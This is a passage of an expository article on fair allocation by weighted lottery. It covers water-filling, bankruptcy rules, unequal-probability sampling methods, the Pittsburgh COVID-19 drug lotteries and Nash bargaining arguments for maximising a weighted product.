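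Information theorists use this version of water-filling to divide a transmitter's power among channels. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) maximises the total data rate, a sum of terms log(1 + p_i h_i/σ²), where p_i is the power on channel i, h_i is the strength of the channel and σ² is the noise. Apart from a constant, each term equals log(σ²/h_i + p_i), so σ²/h_i takes the place of b_i. A channel with a lot of noise for its strength has a large b_i, and it gets no power if its floor in the vessel picture is above the water.

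Starting amounts can also be combined with caps. *Optimal Spectral Design with Prior Information* (2026) gives an example in which two units of water go into five buckets of equal width, some starting higher than others. Two buckets reach their caps, at heights of 1.1 and 1.3. Two more, which start at 1.1 and 1.3, rise to the final level of 2.05. The fifth starts at 3.0 and gets nothing. *Ruin Theory for Energy-Efficient Resource Allocation in UAV-assisted Cellular Networks* (2020) adds weights. In the notation used here, its formula is min(c_i, max(0, w_i t − b_i)), where c_i is now a cap on the amount added.

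### People who need different amounts, and limits that come to light late

When people need different amounts a_i of a resource, water-filling should divide their expected use, x_i = a_i p_i. A person whose chance cannot exceed c_i cannot have an expected use above a_i c_i, so

x_i = min(a_i c_i, w_i t), and p_i = x_i / a_i

Suppose Kim needs two units of the resource, the others need one each, and the budget is three units. Kim's expected use can now be as high as 2, so the figures that were impossible at the start of this section, (1.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15), are a valid division. Kim's chance is half of 1.5, or 0.75. Lee's chance falls from 1 to 0.9 because Kim can now use more of the budget, even though Lee's weight, need and cap have not changed.

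The result is different when a person's size counts in the weight as well as in the budget. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) finds, for a problem of this kind, that size cancels out, so everyone below their cap gets the same rate. Exactly one rate meets the budget. Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands*, reach the same result for a food bank in New York State that delivers to several sites by truck. A site that is twice as large has twice the exponent and uses twice as much food for each unit of its allocation. The product is largest when every site gets the same amount relative to its size, except that no site gets more than it can use.

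The food bank faces a further difficulty because the driver learns how much each site needs only on arrival. Suppose a truck carries 200 meals to two sites, and each needs either 80 or 120. If both need 120, the best division is 100 each. If the first needs 120 and the second 80, each should get what it needs. A driver who finds that the first site needs 120 cannot know whether to leave 100 or 120. Sinclair and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no rule can always produce the division that would be fair in hindsight.

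Their solution is to recalculate the allocation at each stop, using average figures for the sites still to come. In simulations with 100 sites, whose average demand was 15 units, the largest error at any site averaged 2.16 units, compared with 6.68 for meeting each site's demand in full until the food ran out. A lottery organiser can usually avoid the problem by setting chances only after everyone has applied and all the caps are known.

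### Limits on groups

Some limits apply to several people together. Suppose Kim and Lee come from the same hospital, and the organiser caps their combined chances at 1.5. Everyone's chance rises in proportion to their weight, as before. Kim and Lee reach the joint limit at a level of 0.094, with chances of 0.94 and 0.56, and both stop there. The remaining 1.5 places go to the others, who get 0.75, 0.375 and 0.375.

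Babaioff and Feige (2019), in *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare*, study this method for people such as students who rent a flat together and can compensate one another with money for getting a worse room. No group of students may get more in total than it would from the room allocation that suits it best. The method raises everyone's benefit at the same rate. When a group reaches its limit, its members' benefits stop rising while the others' continue to rise. At least one more person's benefit stops rising in each round, so n people need at most n rounds.

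The method works if the limits are *submodular*. Write f(S) for the most that group S may have in total. The limits are submodular if, for any two groups S and T,

f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)

Equivalently, adding a person to a group raises that group's limit by no more than adding the same person to a smaller group within it. Under this condition, if two groups have reached their limits, so has their combination. So once everyone's share has stopped rising, the whole population has reached its limit and nothing is left over. Limits on groups that do not overlap always meet the condition.

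Babaioff and Feige aim for the leximin division, which makes the lowest benefit as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. If chances rise in proportion to the weights, the same method maximises the weighted product, and the proof at the start of this section needs only a small change. Everyone who has stopped by a given level belongs to a group that is at its limit, so any other permitted division could only move chance from them to people who stopped later. The people who stopped later have a higher ratio of chance to weight, so a little extra chance for them adds less to the weighted sum of logarithms than it would for those who stopped earlier.

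Without submodularity, water-filling can stop before all the benefit is shared out. In Babaioff and Feige's example, three people choose between three alternatives. The first is worth nothing to anybody, the second is worth −2 to person 1 and 2 to each of the others, and the third is worth 2 to person 1 and −1 to each of the others. The best choice creates two units of benefit in total. Persons 1 and 2 may have no more than one unit between them, because no alternative would give them more, and the same limit applies to persons 1 and 3. When everyone has half a unit, both pairs are at their limits, so nobody's share can rise, although half a unit remains. The division (0, 1, 1) would have shared out both units. Babaioff and Feige also prove that finding the leximin division is NP-hard without submodularity, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

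The same limits cause even more trouble in a lottery. Suppose three people with equal weights apply for two places, and person 1's chance plus either other person's chance may not exceed 1. Water-filling stops at one half each, where the product is 0.125 and half a place is empty on average. Chances of (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) give a higher product, 0.148, but still leave a third of a place empty on average. The only way to fill both places is (0, 1, 1), which makes the product zero. Before calculating anything, the organiser has to decide whether it is worse to waste part of a place or to leave someone with no chance. Quotas on citizens' panels can overlap in similar ways.

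### Dividing a bankrupt estate

Water-filling is also an old way to divide money. In a bankruptcy problem, several people have claims on an estate that is too small to pay them all. The estate corresponds to k and each person's claim to their cap, so if the weights are equal, everyone gets min(c_i, t). Economists call this rule *constrained equal awards*, and Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces it to Maimonides in the twelfth century. Thomson explains it by letting the estate grow from nothing. As in the scan through the sorted caps, everyone shares the estate equally until the smallest claim is paid in full, then the others share any further increase equally until the next claim is met, and so on.

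In *The Bankruptcy Problem*, Dagan and Volij (1993) turned bankruptcy problems into bargaining problems and showed that well-known bargaining solutions lead to old rules for dividing an estate. In *Strategic justification in claims problems*, Hagiwara and Hanato (2019) credit them with showing that Nash's solution, which maximises the unweighted product, gives constrained equal awards.

If the weights equal the claims, everyone below their cap gets c_i t, where the level t is the estate divided by the total of the claims. Since t is never more than 1, the caps have no effect and everyone gets the same fraction of their claim. This is proportional division, which Thomson traces to Aristotle. So claims used as caps only limit what people can get, while claims used as weights determine how fast their shares grow.

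In *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2004) tested people's preference between the two, using an estate of 2,050 and claims totalling 2,490.

| Claims | Equal weights | Weights equal to claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1,980 and 510 | 1,540 and 510 | 1,630 and 420 |
| 1,640 and 850 | 1,200 and 850 | 1,350 and 700 |

When Gächter and Riedl asked people what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, the answers were closest to proportional division. In a laboratory experiment, other people earned their claims in a general knowledge quiz and then bargained over real money. Their agreements were closest to constrained equal awards. These agreements are limited evidence of what people consider fair, because the person with the smaller claim had an obvious reason to press for more than impartial judges would have given.

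Thomson reports an experiment by Bosmans and Schokkaert in which people leaned towards proportional division when investors had lost money in a bankrupt firm, and towards more equal amounts when a pension fund could not pay what it had promised. In a lottery for whole places, everyone usually has the same cap of 1, so an organiser who thinks some people have stronger claims can reflect this only in the weights.

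Gächter and Riedl also tested a third traditional rule, *constrained equal losses*, which subtracts the same amount from every claim but never lets an award fall below zero. If the estate were only 1,000 and the claims were 1,980 and 510, this rule would give everything to the person with the larger claim. Maximising a weighted product could not produce that result with any positive weights, because an award of zero would make the product zero.

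## From probabilities to an actual draw

Water-filling sets each person's chance, but the organiser still has to turn these chances into a list of winners. The four patients have chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and there are two places. A separate draw for each patient would give everyone the right chance but would often admit one or three people. The organiser needs a draw that always picks exactly two. Survey statisticians call this a fixed-size design, which *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) defines as one that gives positive probability only to samples of the required size. Such a draw exists for any chances between 0 and 1 that add up to a whole number.

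### One random number is enough

The simplest method is *systematic sampling*. It places the four chances end to end along a line of length 2, so that A occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.8, B from 0.8 to 1.4, C from 1.4 to 1.8 and D from 1.8 to 2. It then draws one random number u between 0 and 1. The people whose stretches contain the points u and u + 1 win.

| Value of u | First point falls on | Second point falls on | Probability |
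|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | A | B | 0.4 |
| From 0.4 to 0.8 | A | C | 0.4 |
| 0.8 or above | B | D | 0.2 |

A wins in the first two cases, with a total probability of 0.8. B wins in the first and last, with a total of 0.6. C wins with probability 0.4 and D with probability 0.2, as required. The organiser could run this draw with five slips of paper, two marked "A and B", two marked "A and C" and one marked "B and D".

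With k places, the line has length k and the points are u, u + 1, u + 2 and so on up to u + k − 1. The points are 1 apart and nobody's stretch is longer than 1, so the draw picks k different people. If we cut the line into k pieces of length 1 and lay them on top of one another, the points all lie at the same position, u. Person i's stretch covers a total length of p_i and never covers the same position twice, so u falls within it with probability p_i.

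Berger and Tillé (2009) note in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities* that statisticians have proposed more than 50 algorithms for drawing samples with unequal chances. One general approach, the splitting method, writes the chances as a weighted average of two simpler sets, picks one set at random using those weights, and repeats until every chance is 0 or 1. For instance, the patients' chances are 80% of (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0) plus 20% of (0, 0.6, 0.4, 1). Choosing between these sets settles whether A or D gets a place, and a second random choice settles whether B or C gets the other.

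### Why drawing names one at a time fails

A more obvious method is to put four tickets for A in a hat, three for B, two for C and one for D, draw a winner, remove that person's other tickets and draw again. A has a 0.4 chance of winning the first draw. A can also win the second, after B, C or D has won the first, so A's total chance is

0.4 + 0.3 × 4/7 + 0.2 × 4/8 + 0.1 × 4/9 = 0.716

The same calculation gives B 0.608, C 0.441 and D 0.235. A would need an average chance of 0.4 in each draw to reach 0.8, but 40% of the time A has already won before the second draw and cannot win again. This raises the others' chances, and D's ends up 17% higher than the intended 0.2.

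Yu (2012), in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement*, proves that this method always makes the chances at least as even as the tickets, and that the chances become more even as the number of places grows. When there are as many places as people, everyone wins whatever their weight.

The mistake is easy to make because common software uses this method. Free Range Stats' *Sampling without replacement with unequal probabilities* (2024) quotes the statistician Thomas Lumley's warning that R's *sample()* function draws people one at a time, and that many users do not realise the resulting chances of selection are not proportional to the weights they enter. *A Note on R Function base::sample()* quotes Tillé making the same criticism.

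For the four patients, the error lowers the weighted product only slightly, by about as much as losing a hundredth of a place would. The error is more serious for people who should be certain of a place, such as Kim and Lee among the five applicants in the previous section. Drawing names one at a time would leave Kim without a place about 4% of the time and Lee about 11% of the time.

Rejecting unsuitable draws and starting again can also distort the chances. Suppose the organiser returns all the tickets after each draw and starts over if the same person wins twice. Yu proves that the chances are then even closer to equal than when names come out one at a time. For the four patients, the chances are 0.69, 0.60, 0.46 and 0.26.

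Suppose instead that the organiser makes a separate draw for each patient, using the correct chances, and repeats all four draws until exactly two patients win. This distorts the chances in the other direction, to 0.86, 0.66, 0.34 and 0.14. The organiser can correct for this in advance by using chances of 0.74, 0.57, 0.43 and 0.26 in the separate draws, which gives the patients the intended final chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Berger and Tillé give a method, due to Deville, for finding these starting chances. The resulting draw is called *conditional Poisson sampling*. It is the most random draw possible with the given chances and a fixed number of winners.

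### Who wins together

The selection probabilities do not determine which people win together. In the systematic draw above, A and D never both win. In the lottery described in the first section, they won together with probability 0.2, although each person's own chance was the same in both lotteries. The weighted product depends only on those individual chances, so an organiser cannot use it to choose between the two lotteries.

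In a systematic draw, the order of the list affects who wins together. Listing the patients as A, B, D, C produces the same lottery as in the first section. An organiser who chooses the order therefore has some control over who wins together, even when u is random. Shuffling the list before the draw removes that control.

*Sampford's method* does not depend on the order of the list. SAS's *Sampford’s PPS Method*, part of the manual for a statistical package, sets out the steps:

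1. Pick the first person with probability proportional to p_i.
2. Pick each later person from the full list, with probability proportional to p_i/(1 − p_i).
3. If anyone appears twice, discard all the picks and start again.

The ratios in the second step are 4, 1.5, 0.67 and 0.25 for the four patients. They favour people with large chances by just enough to make up for the discarded draws, so everyone's final chance is exactly p_i. Anyone with a chance of 1 has to get a place before the draw begins, since their ratio would be infinite. About a third of attempts fail in this small example, but nearly all can fail when there are many places and large chances. Berger and Tillé cite a case with 86 units and a sample of 36 in which an attempt has about a 10⁻³⁶ probability of success. Other algorithms can produce the same lottery with fewer attempts.

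Making a separate draw for each person is called *Poisson sampling*. For the four patients, it fills exactly two places only 43% of the time. It picks three or four people 28% of the time, and one or none another 28% of the time.

| Chance that both win | Systematic, listed A, B, C, D | Systematic, shuffled | Sampford | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
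| A and D | 0 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| B and D | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The Poisson column adds up to more than 1 because three people can win at once, which counts as three pairs.

These differences hardly matter if the applicants are strangers who each care only about their own result, but they matter a lot to families. Suppose the places are visas, and A and D are a married couple who will move only if they can both go. With the list in its original order, the systematic draw never selects them both, though A's own chance is 0.8. Listing the applicants as A, B, D, C gives the couple a 0.2 chance of going together, the highest possible because D's own chance is only 0.2.

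Sometimes the aim is to stop people from losing together. Suppose the places are doses of a protective drug, and B and C are a village's only nurses, so the village will have no nurse if both fall ill. With two doses, B and C both miss out exactly when A and D both win. The chance of this is zero in the original systematic draw, 0.12 with Sampford's method and 0.2 with the list that suits the married couple. Under Poisson sampling, B and C can both miss out even when A and D don't both win, and the chance that they both miss out is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

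Larger lotteries raise the same issue for whole neighbourhoods. If the list is sorted by neighbourhood and one neighbourhood's chances add up to 7.3, a systematic draw always gives it seven or eight places. If that neighbourhood has 73 residents with a chance of 0.1 each, the number of winners under Poisson sampling would typically differ from 7.3 by two or three. But sorting also keeps neighbours from winning together. A couple who each have a chance of 0.1 and are next to each other on the list can never both win, because their combined stretch is shorter than the distance between two points.

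Tillé (1996), in *Some remarks on Unequal Probability Sampling Designs Without Replacement*, shows that no method that works through a list in order can guarantee every pair a chance of winning together or make the result independent of the list's order. Shuffling the list first usually gives every pair some chance, but it loses the even spread between neighbourhoods.

*Exponential inequalities for sampling designs* (2020) lists Sampford's method and conditional Poisson sampling among the methods that statisticians have proved to be *negatively associated*, so no two people are more likely to win together than they would be in independent draws. Systematic sampling does not guarantee this. In the original draw, D wins only when B does, so their joint chance is 0.2 instead of the 0.12 that independent draws would give. An organiser who knows nothing about the ties between applicants therefore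 has good reason to prefer Sampford's method or conditional Poisson sampling, though one who knows the ties may do better to choose the pairs deliberately.

### When people need different amounts

If the married couple is entered as one applicant who needs two places, a draw may be unable to use the whole supply. Suppose two couples with equal weights apply for three visas. The formula for different needs, from the second section, gives each couple a chance of 3/4, so that the expected use is 2 × 3/4 + 2 × 3/4 = 3 visas. No lottery can deliver those chances, because both couples would sometimes have to win together, which takes four visas. At most one couple can win, so the best equal chance is 1/2, and one visa is always left over.

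In other cases, a suitable lottery does exist. In the example where patient A needed two units, the others needed one each, and the budget was two units, the chances were 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for D. Choosing A alone with probability 0.4, B and C with probability 0.4, and B and D with probability 0.2 gives everyone the right chance and always uses two units. The organiser has to check which combinations fit the budget and whether any lottery over them produces the required chances.

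Those four chances add up to 1.6, so the number of winners has to vary. *Sequential Unequal Probability Sampling For Stream Population* (2021) handles fractional totals by adding a phantom entry to the list. In one of its examples, the chances add up to 9.59, so the phantom gets 0.41 and the draw always picks ten entries. If the phantom is one of them, only nine real entries win. This keeps the number of winners within one of its average but does not control how much they use. A systematic draw on A, B, C, D and a phantom with a chance of 0.4 would pick A and C 40% of the time, and they need three units between them. Another 40% of the time it would pick B and the phantom, leaving one unit unused. The organiser has to keep some units in reserve or accept chances that differ from the formula.

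### The remdesivir lottery

In spring 2020, US hospitals were running short of remdesivir, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* (White, McCreary and colleagues, 2022) describes a weighted lottery that the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center ran across 21 hospitals. White and colleagues believed it was the first used to allocate a scarce treatment in clinical medicine. The drug had originally gone to one large hospital in Pittsburgh, and the health system shared it among all 21.

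Every patient who met the federal criteria for emergency use of the drug was eligible. Over 24 days, there were 93 eligible patients and 55 courses of treatment. The allocation team started with a baseline chance and adjusted it for each patient. Living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood added 25% of the baseline, and so did working in a frontline essential job, such as nursing or driving a bus. Patients whom doctors expected to die within a year from another condition lost 50%. The team later applied the same reduction to patients on a ventilator or a heart-lung machine, after evidence emerged that the drug was less likely to help them.

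White and colleagues give the example of a nurse's aide from a disadvantaged neighbourhood when the baseline chance was 50%. The two increases raised his chance to 75%, so he would receive the drug if a random number from 1 to 100 was 75 or lower. The random number generator produced 11, so he qualified. Each patient entered only once, and the staff who ran the draw did not know the patients' demographic details. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020), which sets out the procedure, requires two people to witness and record each number.

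The lottery allocated all 55 courses. White and colleagues compared patients' average chances with those they would have had without weights.

| Patients | Average chance without weights | Average chance with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline essential workers | 47% | 60% |
| From disadvantaged neighbourhoods | 48% | 57% |
| Expected to die within a year | 42% | 26% |
| On a ventilator or heart-lung machine | 70% | 57% |

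The change for the last group was not statistically significant. The differences in who actually won were not significant either, which is unsurprising with only 93 patients. The lottery allocated the drug to 61% of Black patients and 59% of White patients. White and colleagues concluded that a weighted lottery is feasible in hospitals and that others could adapt it to different shortages. They also cautioned that equal access might not be enough, since Pennsylvania's guidelines aimed to reduce racial disparities in health outcomes, not merely to avoid worsening them.

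If the adjustments are the weights, the lottery's chances are in the right proportions to maximise the weighted product, since a patient with a weight of 1.5 has 1.5 times the chance of a patient with a weight of 1 who faces the same baseline. But the chances add up to the wrong total, because the policy calculates the baseline by dividing the number of courses by the expected number of patients instead of their total weight. Suppose there are 25 courses for 100 patients, 40 with a weight of 1.25 and 60 with a weight of 1. The policy gives them chances of about 31% and 25%, which would use 27.5 courses on average. Dividing 25 by the total weight of 110 gives the correct chances, 28.4% and 22.7%. The policy also has no step for sharing out the excess when someone's chance would exceed 100%, as the nurse's aide's would if the baseline were above two thirds.

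The baseline also changed with the supply, so two patients with the same weight could have different chances in different weeks. Because each patient had a separate draw, the number of winners was random. If 93 patients each had a chance of 59%, the number of winners would typically vary by about five in either direction. The team set the baseline slightly too high to avoid leaving any of the drug unused, and the supply ran out for the last three days. A fixed-size draw would have avoided the random variation, but the team would have had to wait for a full list of patients, and people with COVID-19 pneumonia could not wait long.

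The same health system's later antibody lottery came closer, because it had a list of all 10,834 eligible people before it allocated the 450 doses. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* reports that the 1,800 people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods each had two entries, and 131 of them won. Maximising the weighted product with weights of 2 and 1 would give this group 128 doses on average. Drawing names one at a time would give it about 127, since that method's error is small when only a few people in a hundred can win. A much larger gap opened after the draw, when 181 of the 450 winners declined the drug, staff could not reach 86, and only 125 received it.

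## The Nash bargaining argument for multiplying

A draw can deliver many different sets of chances, so the organiser needs a reason to prefer the ones that maximise a weighted product. The oldest argument is in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash considered two people who can cooperate in several ways if both agree, and worked out how much each should expect to gain.

Nash measured gains with a utility function, which assigns numbers to prospects so that a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A person's preferences do not determine the function's zero point or the size of its units. Nash set the zero point at the outcome in which the two people do not cooperate, and left each person's unit arbitrary. Every possible agreement is then a point (u_1, u_2) on a graph. Because the two can also agree to a lottery, the set of points is convex, meaning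 it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack 5, so the product of their gains is 60, and no other trade gives a higher product. Maximising the sum of the gains would instead leave the ball with Bill, who values it at 2 units against Jack's 1. But adding the gains makes sense only if their units represent equal satisfaction, and one of Jack's might represent ten times as much as one of Bill's.

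### Why four axioms force the product

Nash's solution follows from four conditions. Each has a simple meaning when A and B are competing for one place and can divide only the chances of getting it.

1. *Efficiency*: the two people do not settle for one agreement if another would give both of them more. In the lottery, the chances must add up to 1, so the place never stays empty.
2. *Symmetry*: if swapping the two people leaves the set of options unchanged, they gain equally. Two applicants who differ only in name get the same chance.
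3. *Invariance to rescaling*: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change the agreement. The chances do not depend on how much the place is worth to each applicant.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some options disappear but the agreement is still available, the agreement stays the same. If A and B would have half a chance each, a new rule that caps B's chance at 0.7 changes nothing.

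Nash built the third condition into his definition of the problem, rather than listing it as an assumption, because he thought utility had no natural unit. He defended the fourth by arguing that two people who would settle on a particular bargain should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the other bargains.

To see why these conditions lead to the product, take the point where u_1 × u_2 is largest and choose the units so that this point is (1, 1). No available point can then have a sum above 2. Suppose that (1 + a, 1 + b) did, so that a + b is positive. A lottery that gives this point a small probability ε, and (1, 1) the rest, would have the product

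(1 + εa)(1 + εb) = 1 + ε(a + b) + ε²ab

For a small enough ε, the last term is too small to matter and the product is above 1. This contradicts the assumption that 1 is the largest product, so every available point must lie on or below the line u_1 + u_2 = 2.

A large enough square with one side on that line, symmetric about the diagonal u_1 = u_2, contains all the available points. If every point in the square were available, the solution would have to be (1, 1) by efficiency and symmetry. Since (1, 1) is among the points that are actually available, it is also the solution for them by independence. Changing back to the original units gives the point with the largest product.

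When there is only one place to share, the first three conditions are enough to give A and B a half chance each. Whatever the place is worth to each of them, rescaling turns their options into the triangle p_A + p_B ≤ 1, which is symmetric. Independence matters only when the options are still asymmetric after rescaling, for instance because of a cap or because some outcomes benefit both people.

A bargaining argument may not apply to a public lottery. Nash assumed that both people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Either can also refuse to cooperate, which leaves both with nothing. Patient D has no such power over the treatment programme. Nash did call his solution a "fair bargain", and he noted that it might be an agreement "to use a probability method to decide who is to gain". But an organiser who relies on his axioms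 has to defend them as conditions of fairness, not just as predictions of what skilled bargainers would accept. Invariance to rescaling is the hardest to defend because it makes the size of a benefit irrelevant.

### Dropping symmetry to get weights

Nash's product gives both people an exponent of 1. Brown and colleagues trace the weighted version to two papers from the 1970s. Harsanyi and Selten studied bargainers who are unsure what kind of opponent they face, and used the probabilities of the different kinds as the exponents in the product (*A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, 1972). Kalai worked out which solutions satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry (*Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, 1977).

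Without symmetry, the other axioms do not determine how to divide the simplest set of options, the triangle u_1 + u_2 ≤ 1. Suppose we give the first person 3/4 and the second 1/4. This choice settles every other case. For any other set of options, we find the point where u_1³ × u_2 is largest and choose the units so that it becomes (3/4, 1/4). At that point, the logarithm of the product, 3 log u_1 + log u_2, rises at a rate of 3 ÷ 3/4 = 4 in the first person's utility and 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4 in the second's. Since the rates are equal, moving slightly towards any option with a sum above 1 would increase the product. The product is already at its largest, so no such option exists. The whole set therefore fits inside the triangle (leaving out options that give someone less than zero), and by independence the solution is again (3/4, 1/4).

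The axioms don't determine whether the triangle should be split 3 to 1 or 30 to 1. Nash described symmetry as equality of bargaining skill, so unequal weights in his theory most naturally mean that one person bargains better. An organiser who gives A a weight of 4 because A is the most ill uses the same exponent for a very different reason, and needs a separate argument for the number.

Kalai's result about replication gives the weights a more useful meaning. He proved that the weighted solutions are exactly those that come from applying the symmetric solution to copies of the two people. Suppose that three sisters want to rent a flat together and B wants it alone. If the sisters get the flat with probability p, and all four people count equally, the product is

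p × p × p × (1 − p) = p³(1 − p)

This is largest when p is 3/4, the same value as for one applicant with a weight of 3. Giving someone a weight of 3 therefore means counting them as three identical people who win and lose together.

Replacing an applicant with copies who can win separately may change the other applicants' chances. If there are two places and two applicants, with weights of 3 and 1, both applicants are certain to get in. If three people with a weight of 1 each replaced the first applicant, there would be four people for two places, and the second applicant's chance would fall from 1 to one half.

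Replication also makes cheating possible. According to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), Kalai noticed that a player can often gain by pretending to be several players. If A and B are equals competing for one place, each has a chance of one half, but A could raise this to three quarters by registering under three names. The organiser therefore has to decide who counts as a separate applicant before multiplying.

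### A guarantee that replaces two of the axioms

Anbarci and Sun use a weighted form of an axiom called *midpoint domination*. Under the original axiom, each of two people must do at least as well as if a fair coin decided who chose the outcome. With weights of 3 for A and 1 for B, A would instead choose with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. If each would leave the other with nothing, A must get at least three quarters of A's maximum, and B at least one quarter of B's.

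The weighted product always meets this guarantee. If (a, b) is the point where u_A³ × u_B is largest, the slope argument above shows that every available point satisfies

3u_A/a + u_B/b ≤ 4

A could therefore have at most 4a/3, and a is three quarters of that. B could have at most 4b, and b is one quarter of that.

The same line also gives a proof in the other direction. If every non-negative point on or below it were available, the guarantee would entitle A to at least a and B to at least b, and (a, b) is the only such point that gives both people that much. By independence, (a, b) must also be chosen from the real, smaller set. This proof uses neither symmetry nor invariance to rescaling, so someone who thinks the size of a benefit should matter has to reject the guarantee or independence as well.

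### Ranking every outcome for any number of people

Bargaining theory picks one point from a set, but an organiser may also want to compare two imperfect lotteries, and there are usually more than two applicants. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived the product as a measure of social welfare for any number of people. They measured each person's gains from one of the worst states imaginable for everyone, so their zero point does not depend on anyone's power to block an agreement.

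Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, gives a similar result. Among all symmetric measures that rise whenever one person's utility rises, only the product ranks outcomes in the same way whatever units we use for each person. For two people with positive utilities, the proof takes three steps:

1. By symmetry, the utilities (x, 1) and (1, x) are equally good.
2. Multiply the second person's utilities by y. If the units do not matter, (x, y) and (1, xy) are also equally good.
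3. Any two pairs with the same product are therefore equally good. Since raising someone's utility is always an improvement, a pair with a larger product is better.

With more people, the second step can combine two people's utilities at a time until only the product is left.

Moulin contrasts this with the sum of utilities and leximin. The sum is the only measure that is unaffected when we move each person's zero separately. Leximin needs only a common scale on which we can tell whose utility is higher, and it is the only measure with this property under which a transfer that reduces inequality never makes the outcome worse. So the product suits an organiser who can identify a zero point for everyone but cannot say whether a place benefits A twice as much as B. The product also gives applicants no reason to misreport how much they want a place. Moulin points out that applicants gain by exaggerating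 when the organiser maximises the sum, and by understating when the organiser equalises utilities.

### A scale on which adding and equalising agree

Another argument for the product starts from the conflict between maximising the sum of utilities and making them equal, both of which require a common scale. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, proposed that an outcome is acceptable only if we can rescale people's utilities so that it is both efficient (it maximises their sum) and equitable. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, credits Shapley with showing that Nash's solution is the only one that always passes this test and does not depend on the original units.

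The argument also works with weights and any number of people. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.

1. Find the outcome that maximises Σ w_i log u_i, and rescale each person's utility so that it equals 1 there. Rescaling only adds constants to the sum of logarithms, so the same outcome still maximises it.
2. Take any other outcome, with utilities v_i, and mix in a small probability ε of it. Person i's utility becomes 1 + ε(v_i − 1), so the sum of logarithms starts to change at a rate of Σ w_i (v_i − 1). This rate cannot be positive, because the sum was already at its maximum.
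3. It follows that Σ w_i v_i is at most 1, which is the weighted sum when everyone has a utility of 1. The original outcome therefore maximises the weighted sum.
4. An outcome that gave everyone at least 1 and someone more would have a weighted sum above 1, which is impossible. So the original outcome also makes the lowest utility as high as possible, and everyone has the same amount.

No other outcome can pass both tests. Suppose that, on some scale, an outcome gives everyone a utility of 1 and maximises the weighted sum. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. For any available utilities v_i,

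Σ w_i log v_i ≤ log(Σ w_i v_i) ≤ log 1 = 0

The outcome that gives everyone 1 reaches 0, so it maximises the sum of logarithms and is the outcome we started with.

This uniqueness depends on requiring equal utilities. With three or more people, though not with two, it can fail if we ask only for the highest possible minimum. Suppose A and B compete for one place, worth 1 to either of them, while C already has a separate place. If we scale C's utility so that C's place is worth 0.01, the total utility is 1.01 however we divide the chances between A and B. The lowest utility is C's 0.01, as long as A and B each have at least a 1% chance. Splits of 90 to 10 and 40 to 60 therefore both maximise the sum and the minimum. We get half each only if we require all three utilities to be equal on some scale.

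For the four patients, maximising the sum does very little to narrow the choice of lottery. Their weights, divided by 10, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rescaled utilities are p_A/0.8, p_B/0.6, p_C/0.4 and p_D/0.2. The weighted sum is therefore half the total of the four chances, so it equals 1 for every lottery that fills both places. All these lotteries maximise the sum, but only (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) also makes the rescaled utilities equal. We also have to find these chances before we can construct the scale. Someone who already has a trustworthy measure of how much each patient would benefit has no obvious reason to replace it with this scale.

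Rachmilevitch shows that, with two people, the product is a compromise between the sum and equality, in the sense that each person's utility under Nash's solution lies between what that person would get from maximising the sum and from equalising utilities. With three people, someone's utility can fall outside that range. In an example adapted from his, one place is worth 10 to A, 6 to B and 1 to C, and all three have equal weights.

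| Aim | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | C's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal utilities | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest product | 3.33 | 2 | 0.33 |

B does better under the product than under either alternative. Maximising the sum gives everything to A, and equalising gives C a 79% chance of the place to make up for how little C benefits from it.

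### The choice of zero point

In the irrigation example, moving one farm's zero point changed every farm's share. The zero point matters just as much in medicine. Suppose that A and B have equal weights and both need the only place for a treatment that always works. Without it, A can have another treatment that works 40% of the time, while B has no alternative. Let p be A's chance of getting the place.

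If the zero point is what happens to each person without the place, A's expected gain is 0.6p and B's is 1 − p. The 0.6 scales the product without changing where it peaks, so the product is largest when each has a chance of one half. If the zero point is having no chance of recovery, A's utility is 0.4 + 0.6p and B's is still 1 − p. The product (0.4 + 0.6p)(1 − p) is largest when p is 1/6.

| Zero point | A's chance of the place | A's chance of recovery | B's chance of recovery |
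|---|---|---|---|
| What happens without the place | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
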